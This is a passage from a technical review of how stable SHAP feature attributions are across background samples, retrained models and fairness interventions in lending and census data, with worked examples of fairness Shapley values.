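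More background data usually reduces the disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background cases, but in only 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data, using the whole training set of 313 people as background removed nearly all of it. On German Credit, the top three still differed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons for the neural networks, because KernelSHAP was also sampling 1,024 of 65,536 feature sets.

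Some analysts stabilise explanations by replacing the background data with a few typical cases found with k-means clustering. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs agree much more closely, but often on a different explanation from the one computed with the full training data. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For a decision tree, the figure was 89% with k-means and 6% with ordinary random samples. Agreement between runs is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is accurate.

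Conditional SHAP doesn't remove the variation either. In a separate test on the diabetes data, conditional SHAP gave the same top three features in 84% of comparisons and marginal SHAP did so in 77%, averaged over two neural networks.

### Estimation error compared with retraining

*The Attribution Impossibility*, by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (May 2026), includes a control that separates estimation error from differences between models. The researchers used breast cancer data with 30 features, or 435 feature pairs. They explained one fixed neural network 20 times with KernelSHAP, drawing new background cases each time. They then compared the results with those from 20 networks trained from different starting weights. They counted a pair as unstable if its flip rate was above 10%.

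| What varied | Unstable pairs | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Background sample of 50 cases | 47 (11%) | 0.03 |
| Background sample of 200 cases | 18 (4%) | 0.02 |
| The trained network | 380 (87%) | 0.28 |

Retraining the network made about eight times as many feature pairs unstable as resampling the 50 background cases did, and the mean flip rate was about nine times as high. Two measurements of tumour size, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98. Their order never changed when the network was kept the same, but it flipped 40% of the time across the retrained networks. Estimation error therefore can't explain the instability of this pair.

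The share of disagreement that comes from the explanation method would probably differ in other settings. Hwang and colleagues also compared the effects of resampling the background data and retraining the model. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, but resampling caused more on the two large ones. This is probably because more training data makes retrained models more alike, while the background stays at 100 cases.

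Hwang and colleagues explained predictions for individuals, while Caraker and colleagues ranked features by global importance. Averaging over many people cancels some of the estimation error, but not all of it if everyone's explanation uses the same background sample. The two studies' results are therefore compatible, but neither study shows how large the error would be for a global ranking on a large dataset.

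### Studies that use several estimators

Anderson and Visweswaran used a different estimator for most kinds of model, but they compared each model's ranking with that of a fairer model of the same kind. A bias that affects both rankings equally would mostly cancel out. The choice of estimator therefore only slightly weakens the claim that the ranking changed within a given kind of model, as long as the background data, output scale and treatment of unknown features stayed the same.

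The effect of the explanation method is a bigger problem for comparisons between kinds of model, such as the finding that neural networks' feature rankings shifted more than logistic regression's. DeepSHAP's approximation errors may change when a network changes, and path-dependent TreeSHAP is sensitive to the order of splits, while KernelSHAP is nearly exact for a linear score. Logistic regression could therefore look more stable partly because its attributions are easier to compute.

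The best way to check how much of the disagreement comes from the explanation method would be to explain every model with KernelSHAP, using the same background data and output scale, and to repeat each explanation several times. Hwang and colleagues used the same estimators for all their models for this reason. Balfaqih and Arief used a single estimator and still found large differences between models, which their feature-deletion test suggests were mostly real.

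## Why are some models' attributions less stable than others'?

In Anderson and Visweswaran's study, logistic regression kept nearly the same feature ranking after the fairness intervention on all three datasets, while the neural network's ranking changed a lot on two of them. Correlated features and randomness in training probably matter more here than the neural network's non-linearity. Non-linearity makes attributions more complicated, but it doesn't by itself make them change when a lender retrains a model. Correlated features can also make a linear model's attributions unstable.

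### What non-linearity does to a SHAP value

Revealing a feature changes a linear score by the same amount in every order. As noted earlier, its SHAP value is therefore its weight wᵢ times its difference from the background mean mᵢ:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)

In a linear model, a feature's global importance is the absolute value of its coefficient, |wᵢ|, times the feature's average distance from its mean. Two features swap ranks only if these scaled coefficients cross. If income's importance is 0.6 and neighbourhood's is 0.4, retraining has to close the gap of 0.2 before the ranking changes. The formula holds for marginal SHAP whether or not the features are correlated, but for conditional SHAP only if they are independent. In logistic regression, it applies to the log-odds, not the probability.

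Now take the simplest interaction, a score of x₁x₂, with features that are independent in the background data. The average score is m₁m₂ when both features are unknown, x₁m₂ when only x₁ is known, m₁x₂ when only x₂ is known, and x₁x₂ when both are known. Revealing x₁ first therefore changes the score by (x₁ − m₁)m₂, and revealing it second changes the score by (x₁ − m₁)x₂. The SHAP value is the average of the two:

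φ₁ = ½(x₁ − m₁)(x₂ + m₂)

The credit for x₁ now depends on the applicant's value of x₂ and on the background mean of x₂. This can produce different rankings in different groups. Suppose x₁ is 1 or 3 equally often in two equally large groups, while x₂ is 3 for everyone in Group A and 1 for everyone in Group B. With both groups as background, the importances are:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2.5 | 2.0 |
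| Group B | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Everyone | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the score were x₁ + x₂, both features would have an importance of 1.0 in both groups.

An interaction can also cause a fairness intervention on one feature to change the importance of another. Suppose the lender replaces x₂ with its average, 2, for everyone. The importance of x₁ falls from 2.5 to 2.0 in Group A and rises from 1.5 to 2.0 in Group B, even though the lender did nothing to x₁. In the additive score, the importance of x₁ would stay at 1.0. This may be one reason Anderson and Visweswaran's correlations for Black and non-Black patients on the bleeding data differed by 0.10 to 0.16 for the three non-linear models but by only 0.01 for logistic regression. The contrast was weaker on the two smaller datasets, where the difference for logistic regression was 0.07, the same as for XGBoost.

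Non-linearity makes a feature's attribution vary from one person in the data to another, but attributions vary between trained models only if training produces different functions. For example, a model that computes x₁x₂ is non-linear, yet it gives the same person the same attributions every time an analyst explains it with the same background data.

### Similar people and different groups

Some research on the stability of explanations holds the model fixed and studies variation between people. In *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) propose a way to measure how much SHAP values differ between a person and similar people. For each person, they generate plausible counterfactuals with several random seeds, pool them, remove duplicates and keep the nearest ones. They then compare SHAP values on the log-odds scale, using the same background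 data throughout. They apply this method to logistic regression, a neural network, and single, boosted and bagged decision trees on four datasets common in fairness research, and compare the stability of explanations between groups.

By the formula above, a feature's SHAP value in logistic regression changes only if the feature itself does, by its weight times the change. In the product model, raising x₂ from 1 to 3 for someone with x₁ = 3 also raises the SHAP value of x₁, from 1.5 to 2.5. But some of the measured shift is unavoidable in any model, because a counterfactual has a different predicted outcome and its SHAP values must add up to a different total. A better test of non-linearity would measure only the changes in the SHAP values of features that stayed the same. A model that is fragile in this sense may still give the same explanations after retraining.

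Explanations can also be less accurate for one group than for another. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, looked for the causes of such gaps in LIME explanations. They simulated data with an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, and varied four things:

- the disadvantaged group's share of the training data, from 5% to 50%
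- how much of that group's range on one feature the training data covered
- whether that feature had the same effect on the outcome in both groups
- how strongly a feature that the model lacked affected the outcome

The gap between groups widened when the training data covered less of the range, when the feature's effects differed more, and when the missing feature mattered more. It widened more for neural networks than for linear models. Results on census income data were consistent with the findings on differing effects and missing features.

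A feature interacts with group membership when its effect differs between groups. In the simulation, the feature's coefficient was 0.5 in the advantaged group and 0.5, −0.5 or −1.5 in the disadvantaged group. A neural network can learn this difference, and LIME's linear approximation may then fit one group less well than the other. A linear model can't learn it, so LIME's approximation has less room for error. This is a disadvantage of non-linear models when comparing explanations across groups, but it concerns how well an explanation fits one model, not whether the explanation would stay the same after retraining.

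### Real applicants don't fully determine a flexible model

Retraining a flexible model can change its attributions even if its predictions for every real applicant stay the same, because its predictions can change for the artificial applicants that SHAP creates.

Suppose income is low or high and neighbourhoods are poor or rich, and nobody with a low income lives in a rich neighbourhood. The other three combinations are equally common. Every model the lender trains predicts repayment with a probability of 0.2 for a low income in a poor neighbourhood, 0.5 for a high income in a poor neighbourhood and 0.8 for a high income in a rich one. With these real applicants as background, someone with a high income in a rich neighbourhood gets the following SHAP values:

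| Prediction for a low income in a rich neighbourhood | Income | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.183 | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 1.0 | 0.017 | 0.283 |

A linear model has to predict 0.5 for the missing combination, because the other three predictions determine its weights. A flexible model could predict anything, and no accuracy test on real applicants would reveal the difference. The predictions of 0.0 and 1.0 reverse the ranking. The flexible model's prediction is unconstrained only because income and neighbourhood are correlated. If all four combinations were common in the training data, an accurate model would have to get the fourth one right too.

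A model's behaviour in such gaps depends partly on which weights training ends with. Training a logistic regression is convex, meaning that its error, as a function of the weights, is shaped like a single bowl. Unless some features duplicate each other exactly, there is usually one best set of weights, and training ends near it from any starting point. A neural network's error has many low points, and different starting weights can lead to different ones. Having many low points is a separate property from being non-linear. For example, a logistic regression with the product of income and neighbourhood as an extra input is non-linear in those features, but its training is still convex.

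### Smoother networks and smaller weights

Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing non-linearity directly in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, because they varied how sharply a network's function bends while keeping its accuracy about the same. Their networks had five layers of 50 units. In each unit, they replaced the usual ReLU function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with softplus, a smooth version with adjustable curvature. They also varied weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

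In one experiment, researchers trained networks to predict whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median. They trained each network on data from before 2012, then retrained it from scratch on the full data, with the same starting weights. They used the gradient as the attribution, which is how steeply the output rises or falls with each feature.

| Activation function | Weight decay | Mean change in gradient |
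|---|---|---|
| ReLU | None | 0.295 |
| ReLU | 0.001 | 0.150 |
| Softplus, more curved | 0.001 | 0.102 |
| Softplus, less curved | 0.001 | 0.076 |
| ReLU | 0.01 | 0.003 |

Reducing the curvature halved the change in the explanations, so this kind of non-linearity matters. But increasing the weight decay tenfold reduced the change by a factor of 50, even with the same sharply bent activation function in every unit. Some of that reduction may be automatic, since smaller weights tend to produce smaller gradients, which can change less. On home equity loan data, however, smoother activation functions and stronger weight decay also made the five most important features more consistent, and that measure doesn't depend on gradient size.

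Meyer and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that when a lender continues training a network on changed data, its weights move by at most

√(L × d / γ) + C

where d is the size of the change in the data, γ is the weight decay, L is the original network's sensitivity to its inputs, and C is a small constant. They then show that the gradients can't change much if the weights don't. This is an upper limit, so it explains why weight decay can help without implying that a network with little of it must be unstable.

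Even with some weight decay, the networks' SHAP values were unstable. After the researchers added a little random noise to the loan data and retrained, on average, 70% of an applicant's five most important features stayed in the top five with the same sign. All five did so for only 9% of applicants. KernelSHAP's estimation error may account for some of this instability.

### No ranking fits models that disagree

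Correlation between features is the main rival explanation. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues set out three things that a user might want from a ranking of features:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature more importance.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

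Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if two of the models being compared order some pair of features oppositely. Suppose one model gives income more importance than neighbourhood, and another does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first, and a stable ranking has to put the same one first for both models. Whichever feature comes first, the ranking is unfaithful to the model that relies more on the other. The researchers checked the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

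The proof is short and involves neither non-linearity nor correlation. The more substantial question is when good models will rank two features in opposite orders, which Caraker and colleagues answer with a symmetry argument. Suppose income and neighbourhood are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them throughout the population would leave the data looking the same. If a model relies more on income, swapping its two inputs produces a model that has the same error rate but relies more on neighbourhood. If the training algorithm also treats the features alike, the two orders are equally likely, and two retrained models will rank the features differently half the time.

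The symmetry argument also works for uncorrelated features that are exactly equally important, although it is presented as a result about correlated features. Correlation matters because it lets a model shift much more credit from one feature to the other with little loss of accuracy, so features that are only roughly equal in importance can also swap ranks.

Let Δ be the average gap between two features' importances across retrained models, and σ the standard deviation of that gap. If the gap is roughly normally distributed, the share of models with the less common order is p = Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The flip rate, the probability that two models disagree on the order, is then 2p(1 − p).

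| Δ/σ | Models with the less common order | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% |

Caraker and colleagues tested the formula for p on 1,325 correlated feature pairs from six datasets. It was accurate when Δ/σ was at least 0.5, but below that it predicted reversals in 40% of models, when only 18% had them. According to the formula, a kind of model can have unstable rankings because its importances vary a lot between training runs, or because it gives many features nearly the same importance, so a single label such as "non-linear" doesn't explain the instability.

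### Neural networks, boosted trees and forests

On the breast cancer data described earlier, 87% of feature pairs had a flip rate above 10% across retrained neural networks, compared with 37% for XGBoost. This looks like evidence that more flexible models are less stable, but several things differed besides the model. The researchers used KernelSHAP for the networks and TreeSHAP for XGBoost, and estimation error alone had made 11% of pairs unstable in their control. The XGBoost figure also depends heavily on what the researchers allowed to vary:

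| What differed between the 50 XGBoost models | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| Random seed, and the split into training and test data | 37% |
| Random seed only, with each tree trained on a random 80% of cases | 23% |
| Random seed only, with every tree trained on all cases and features | 0% |

XGBoost is non-linear in all three rows. When every tree uses all the data, nothing in its training is random, so each run produces the same model and ranking.

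A lender can't rely on an algorithm with no randomness to keep explanations stable through a fairness intervention, because reweighing and exponentiated gradient reduction change the weights of the training cases and so produce a different model. In another experiment, Caraker and colleagues turned off XGBoost's randomness and trained it on different 80% samples of the data. This made 45 pairs unstable, compared with 67 when the data stayed the same and only XGBoost's own sampling varied.

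Worst perimeter and worst area, two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98, had a higher flip rate in XGBoost (48%) than in the networks (40%), so the networks' greater instability must come from other pairs. In the researchers' grouping, 69% of all pairs, or about 301, consist of features from the same correlated group. But 380 pairs were unstable in the networks, so at least 79 of these combined features from different groups. Collinearity between the two features therefore can't fully explain the networks' instability. Random starting weights, a larger set of equally good models and more evenly spread importance could all contribute.

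Hwang and colleagues found that neural networks' explanations often varied more than those of tree-based models, but not on every dataset. They caution against concluding from this that having more parameters causes the variation.

XGBoost models with deeper trees didn't have clearly less stable attributions. Caraker and colleagues tested three settings on eight datasets and found at least one unstable pair of correlated features on six datasets when trees were two levels deep, on five when they were four levels deep, and on four when they were eight levels deep. The settings also differed in number of trees and learning rate, and eight datasets are too few to show that depth helps. But if interactions were the main cause of instability, the deepest trees, which can model the most interactions, should have had the least stable attributions.

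The way a model combines its trees may matter more than their depth. XGBoost trains each tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree uses income, it also captures most of what neighbourhood could contribute, so later trees gain less from using neighbourhood. For two equally useful features with correlation ρ, the theory predicts that the feature chosen first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, or 5.3 times as much when ρ is 0.9. In simulations of single-split trees, the effect was in the predicted direction but much smaller, with a ratio of only 2.0 between how often the trees used the two features. For trees three levels deep, the ratio was 1.3.

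A random forest trains its trees independently. Some use income first and others use neighbourhood first, so over many trees the credit should even out and the ratio should approach 1. Caraker and colleagues didn't test this prediction. Even if it is correct, the ranking would still be unstable, because two features with nearly equal importance can swap ranks after a tiny change. The importances would be more stable, so a reader who saw the numbers would recognise a near tie. The freight study's forests showed a related pattern. Their top features were fairly stable, but their full ranking was less stable than logistic regression's.

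### Linear models with correlated features

A linear model can be just as unstable as a non-linear one. Suppose an outcome equals 0.6a + 0.4b plus random noise with variance 1, where a and b each have variance 1 and correlation ρ. In an ordinary linear regression on n cases, the variance of the difference between the two estimated weights is about

2 / (n(1 − ρ))

which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. For samples of 1,000 cases:

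| Correlation | Standard deviation of the difference in weights | Flip rate between two samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | Almost 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.14 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 0.45 | 44% |

If two features had a correlation of 0.99, two linear regressions fitted to separate samples would rank them in opposite orders nearly half the time, even though one feature's true weight is 1.5 times the other's. The regressions' predictions would hardly differ, because when one weight is estimated too high, the other is too low by almost the same amount, and their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.03.

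Retraining a linear regression on the same data with a new random seed gives the same weights, so it doesn't reveal this kind of instability. Studies that vary only the seed therefore make linear and logistic regression look more stable than they would be with new data.

The penalty used in training also matters. Lasso is a linear model that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero. If features a and b are nearly identical and together need a weight of 1, the penalty is 1 whether the model splits the weight evenly or gives it all to one feature. Small differences in the sample can then decide which feature gets the credit. *The Attribution Impossibility* treats Lasso as always keeping exactly one feature from a correlated group, which makes the ratio of the kept feature's credit to another's infinite. This claim is too strong, because Lasso can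 keep several features when the correlation is moderate, and the researchers didn't test it. Still, Lasso can pick almost arbitrarily between near duplicates, so even a linear model can have unstable attributions.

A penalty on squared weights, by contrast, favours splitting weight evenly between two features, because the penalty is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for an even split and 1 when one feature has all the weight. Weight decay is a penalty of this kind, which may partly explain why it stabilised Meyer and colleagues' networks so much. Two linear models with different penalties can therefore differ more in stability than a linear model and a well-regularised network.

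### Correlated features with a stable order

Correlation doesn't make a ranking unstable if one feature is clearly more important than the other. In the breast cancer data, mean area and mean concave points (a measure of how indented a tumour cell's outline is) have a correlation of 0.82, but their flip rate across XGBoost models was only 2%. In the 32,581 Lending Club loans that Caraker and colleagues also examined, applicants' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

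In both simulations, larger differences in importance made the order of the features more stable. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, two features whose true effects differed by 0.2 had a flip rate of 48%. The second simulation had a flip rate of zero with the same correlation and difference, using effects of 1.1 and 0.9. The researchers don't reconcile these two results, so neither gives a reliable threshold for how large the difference has to be.

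These conditions mean a lender can't judge stability from the correlation matrix alone. In the same researchers' simulated credit data, income and debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99 and swapped ranks in 8% of cases, while income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98 and never swapped.

The choice of attribution method doesn't explain the unstable pairs either. Flip rates under TreeSHAP and permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error rises when a feature's values are shuffled, have a correlation of 0.46, so the same pairs tend to be less stable under both methods. The overlap between the unstable pairs is weaker evidence. Of the 180 pairs that were unstable under TreeSHAP, 175 were also unstable under permutation importance, but about 164 would be expected even if the two methods' results were unrelated, because 91% of all pairs were unstable under permutation importance.

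### Where a fairness intervention moves credit

Fairness interventions may also change attributions most among correlated features. When a lender wants to narrow a gap between groups while losing little accuracy, moving weight from one correlated feature to another can change the gap a lot and the error only slightly.

The earlier example of model class reliance shows how this works. The outcome was 0.5a + 0.5b plus noise, where a is income and b is neighbourhood wealth, and the most accurate score gives each a weight of 0.5. Suppose the groups' averages differ by 0.4 on income and by 1.0 on neighbourhood wealth. The average scores of the two groups then differ by 0.70. If the lender raises income's weight to 0.75 and lowers neighbourhood's to 0.25, the difference falls to 0.55. The cost in accuracy depends on the correlation between the features:

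| Correlation | Gap in average score | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 to 0.55 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 to 0.55 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.70 to 0.55 | 5% |

In this linear model, the same change in weights has the same effect on fairness in every row, but it reduces accuracy only a tenth as much when the correlation between the features is 0.9 as when it is zero. A method that trades accuracy against fairness will therefore tend to shift importance between correlated features first. The two features start out equally important, and income ends up three times as important as neighbourhood.

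This applies only if the correlated features differ in how closely they track the protected attribute. If the groups' averages differed by the same amount on income and neighbourhood, moving weight between these two features would leave the gap unchanged. Proxies often differ in this way. For example, neighbourhood may reveal much more about an applicant's race than income does.

Begley and colleagues' census results fit this account, because the features that lost predictive power (sex, marital status and family relationship) are strongly related to one another. But neither they nor Anderson and Visweswaran measured whether attributions changed more for correlated features than for uncorrelated ones, so the account remains an inference. A researcher could test it by repeating the intervention with several random seeds and comparing the changes in the two groups. Ordinary retraining should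 shift attribution between two proxies in either direction, whereas a fairness intervention should usually shift it away from the proxy that tracks the protected attribute more closely.

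## Can feature attributions show whether the intervention worked?

Feature attributions can't show on their own whether a fairness intervention worked. A model may treat groups as unequally as before even if it gives race no weight, and it may treat them more equally while giving race more weight. The lender has to measure the gap between groups to find out whether it has narrowed. Attributions can help explain how it narrowed, especially if the analyst attributes the gap itself instead of individual predictions.

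### A model can ignore race and still be unfair

*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposed a test for demographic parity that treats parity as equivalent to a negligible SHAP value for the protected attribute. A mean absolute SHAP value well above zero would therefore indicate a violation. The test can produce both false positives and false negatives.

Suppose the lender's score can include race, written r, which is 1 for Group A and 0 for Group B. The groups are equally large. On average, Group A is 0.4 higher on income (a) and 1.0 higher on neighbourhood wealth (b). Three possible scores are:

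| Score | Global importance of race | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2r | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.5a + 0.5b | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.7r | 0.35 | 0 |

The second score passes the test, but its gap is as large as the first score's because the weight has moved from race to a proxy. The third score fails the test even though its gap is zero.

In 2020, Begley and colleagues produced a case like the second one with real data. They retrained their neural network for the Adult census income data to suppress the influence of sex. The attribution for sex vanished, but the original and retrained networks made the same prediction for over 98% of the test cases, and the demographic parity difference fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The attributions for marital status and family relationship rose, so the network had switched to proxies for sex.

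The attribution of zero was faithful, because the retrained network's output didn't depend on sex as an input. But demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically unrelated to sex, and a model can violate this without using sex at all. People can also make attributions misleading on purpose, which is another reason not to accept a low attribution as proof of fairness.

### A fairer model can use race more

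The opposite error is to see race's attribution rise and conclude that the intervention failed. In the third score above, race has a large attribution because the model uses it to cancel the effects of income and neighbourhood.

*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* gives this interpretation of the increased importance of race in its COMPAS models, and cites an earlier fairness method that had the same effect. The models start from a logistic regression and smooth its scores across a network that links similar people, members of the same racial group, or both.

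This explanation is plausible, but the COMPAS results support it only weakly. The gap between racial groups in the rate of positive predictions was 10.0 percentage points for logistic regression. It was smaller in only one of the five graph models, at 9.6 points, and ranged from 10.6 to 12.3 in the others. A measure of the gaps in error rates improved in four of the five, from 2.5 points to between 1.7 and 1.9. But the published formula for this measure adds the gap in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates, so large gaps in opposite directions would cancel out.

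The logistic regression was also 95.5% accurate, while the models that Begley and colleagues made fairer on COMPAS reached at most about 75%, so one of the regression's inputs may reveal the outcome. In simulated data, the graph models gave the protected attribute more importance than logistic regression did but did not reduce group bias. A rise in the importance of race is therefore no better a sign of success than a fall.

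Begley and colleagues provide clearer evidence. Their correction to the original network brought it close to demographic parity, which suppressing sex had not done. In the corrected model, marital status and several other features still pushed predictions for men and women apart, while sex and family relationship pushed them back together by almost exactly the same amount. An auditor who looked only for a large attribution to sex would have objected to a feature that was helping to close the gap.

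### Dividing the gap among the features

Begley and colleagues could see this offsetting because they had attributed the gap itself. Their fairness Shapley values use the same averaging over orders as SHAP but apply it to a different quantity. For a person with features x, let f(x) be the model's prediction, and define

g(x) = f(x) / P(A) if the person is in Group A

g(x) = −f(x) / P(B) if the person is in Group B

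where P(A) and P(B) are the groups' shares of the population. The value v(S) of a set of features S is the average of g when the features in S have the person's own values and the background data supply the rest. The sign and the divisor always depend on the person's actual group, even when SHAP fills in a different race as an input. The analyst calculates Shapley values from v for each person and averages them over everyone, keeping the signs.

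Dividing by a group's share and then averaging over the whole population gives an average within that group. The formula therefore reduces to something much simpler:

fairness Shapley value of feature i = (mean SHAP value of i in Group A) − (mean SHAP value of i in Group B)

Each person's SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the overall average. The overall average cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the sum rule:

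sum of the fairness Shapley values = (mean prediction in Group A) − (mean prediction in Group B)

In a linear model, a feature's fairness Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the groups' means. For the three scores above:

| Score | Income | Neighbourhood | Race | Sum (the gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2r | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.5a + 0.5b | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.70 |
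| 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.7r | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.70 | 0 |

In the second row, the lender has eliminated race's contribution, but neighbourhood's contribution has grown by the same amount. The negative value in the last row means that race is narrowing the gap. Global importance can't show this because it drops the signs.

The sum rule means that a lender can't reduce the total of the attributions without reducing the gap. Begley and colleagues see this as a protection against hiding unfairness by manipulating the attributions of individual features. But the total equals the gap, which the lender could have measured without any attributions. The fairness Shapley values add a breakdown of that gap by feature.

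The same calculation works for other fairness measures. For example, if the analyst includes only borrowers who repaid, it breaks down the gap in average predictions for those borrowers, which corresponds to the gap in true positive rates.

### Average scores and actual decisions

The sum rule concerns average predictions, whereas demographic parity usually concerns decisions. The gap in average predictions between groups equals the gap in approval rates if the model approves each applicant at random with the predicted probability, but the two can be very different if it applies a threshold.

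*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves a related point about an earlier proposal by Scott Lundberg, a co-inventor of SHAP, to compare the groups' mean SHAP values. Suppose a score is x₁ − x₂, where each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Group A is everyone whose two features match, and Group B is everyone else.

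Everyone in Group A scores 0. Half of Group B scores 1 and the other half −1, so both groups have an average score of 0. The SHAP values of each feature have the same distribution in both groups, and every fairness Shapley value is 0. Yet if the lender approves scores above 0, it approves half of Group B and nobody in Group A.

The lender can avoid this problem by explaining the decision instead of the score. The two features then contribute 0.25 each, which adds up to the 0.50 difference in approval rates.

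### The division depends on the method

Even when the total is correct, different methods can divide it differently among correlated features. In the earlier example, the score equals income, and income has a correlation of 0.9 with neighbourhood wealth. The groups still differ by 1.0 on neighbourhood wealth and 0.4 on income, so the gap in average score is 0.40. Marginal SHAP attributes all of it to income. Conditional SHAP attributes about −0.05 to income and 0.45 to neighbourhood wealth, although the score doesn't use neighbourhood wealth. Begley and colleagues use marginal SHAP because it is more common, but they call conditional SHAP more natural.

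Neither version describes how the features affect one another. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview of these methods, notes that dividing a disparity among features ignores possible causal relationships between them. For instance, if living in a poor neighbourhood lowers people's incomes, part of the disparity attributed to income may be due to where they live.

*Shapley meets Rawls* shows how much the rule for sharing credit can matter. It divides the gap between men and women in two stages, first splitting the true positive rate between the two groups and then splitting each group's part among the features. It also tests whether each feature's contribution differs significantly between the groups. The data are again from the Adult census, with four features. In percentage points, the contributions to the gap were:

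| | Age | Education | Weekly hours | Marital status | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention, Shapley's rule | 22 | 3 | 14 | −15 | 24 |
| Before the intervention, equal-surplus rule | 41 | −8 | 11 | −20 | 24 |
| After the intervention, Shapley's rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The equal-surplus rule gives each feature what it achieves alone and splits the remainder equally. For the same model and gap, it almost doubles the contribution of age. Under both rules, marital status narrows the gap, whereas in Begley and colleagues' original network it was a major cause of unfairness. Both results can be true, because one concerns true positive rates and the other average predictions, and the models differ. But a reader who asked whether marital status makes predictions on this dataset unfair to women would get opposite answers.

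The intervention was post-processing for equalized odds. Afterwards, neither the total gap nor any feature's contribution was statistically significant. A gap may remain, since the 95% confidence interval for the total gap runs from about −1 to 6 points.

The small contributions also don't show how the gap closed, because a breakdown of the gap would be the same whether the true positive rate rose for women or fell for men. The published figures imply that the rate for women rose from about 60% to 66%, while the rate for men fell from about 84% to 69%. Most of the improvement in fairness therefore came from identifying fewer high-earning men.

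The contributions can also fail to shrink in a model that is fair overall, because positive and negative ones can cancel, as *Shapley meets Rawls* points out. Requiring equal contributions from every feature is therefore much stricter than requiring fairness.

### Scrambling or removing a feature

Other fairness-importance measures from 2026 avoid Shapley values. They alter one feature and record how the gap changes:

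- *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) scrambles a feature's values many times and measures the change in the gap in true positive rates. It presents the results in a tooltip for people making parole decisions.
- *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) removes a feature, retrains the model, and tests whether a significant disparity remains. It applies this to American mortgage data and compares the gain in fairness with the loss in predictive performance.
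- Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, offer both a scrambling and a removal version, and retrain the model in each.

The gap after removing a feature depends heavily on whether the lender retrains the model. Suppose the outcome is 0.5a + 0.5b plus noise, the lender's score is 0.5a + 0.5b, and the correlation between the features is 0.9. The gap is 0.70, as before. If the lender removes neighbourhood and retrains, income takes on most of neighbourhood's weight, rising from 0.5 to 0.95, and the gap falls to 0.38. If the lender removes income instead, neighbourhood's weight rises to 0.95 and the gap grows to 0.95.

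| Measure | Income | Neighbourhood | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Shapley value | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Fall in the gap after scrambling, same model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Fall in the gap after removal and retraining | −0.25 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

The first two measures describe the existing model, in which income contributes to the gap. The third describes what would happen if the lender stopped using a feature, and by that measure dropping income would widen the gap. A lender deciding which feature to drop therefore needs the third measure, while an auditor examining the current model needs one of the first two.

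Little and colleagues acknowledge that their scrambling score may miss the contribution of a feature that is correlated with others. Removing a single feature has the same weakness, since the retrained model can use a near duplicate. Their efficient version of the removal score partly avoids this by training 2,000 small random forests, each on a random fifth of the cases and a random fifth of the features, so that a feature's near duplicates are also missing from most of the forests. But the score then describes these small forests rather than the lender's model.

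In their simulation, both scores correctly identified the two of ten features that were related to the protected attribute. On the Adult data, the feature that harmed fairness most was being a husband, which almost directly reveals a person's sex. Weekly working hours harmed fairness but also improved accuracy. On German credit data, loan duration and credit amount improved accuracy without making the model less fair to either sex.

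### When attributions are part of the intervention

Some interventions use attributions during training to penalise a model for relying on sensitive features. This could make the same attributions useless for checking whether the intervention worked. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested this on models that detect hate speech in online comments.

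They first measured the bias in each prediction by replacing the words that identify a social group, such as "black" or "Muslim", with words for another group and recording how much the predicted probability changed. They then checked whether this change was larger when the original identity words had larger attributions.

Two kinds of attribution worked well on ordinary models. One, occlusion, removes a word and measures the effect on the output. The other uses the overall size of a word's gradient and ignores its direction. In one language model, Qwen3-4B, swapping racial words changed predictions by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with the largest gradient-based attributions to those words, but by only 0.09 points in the other half.

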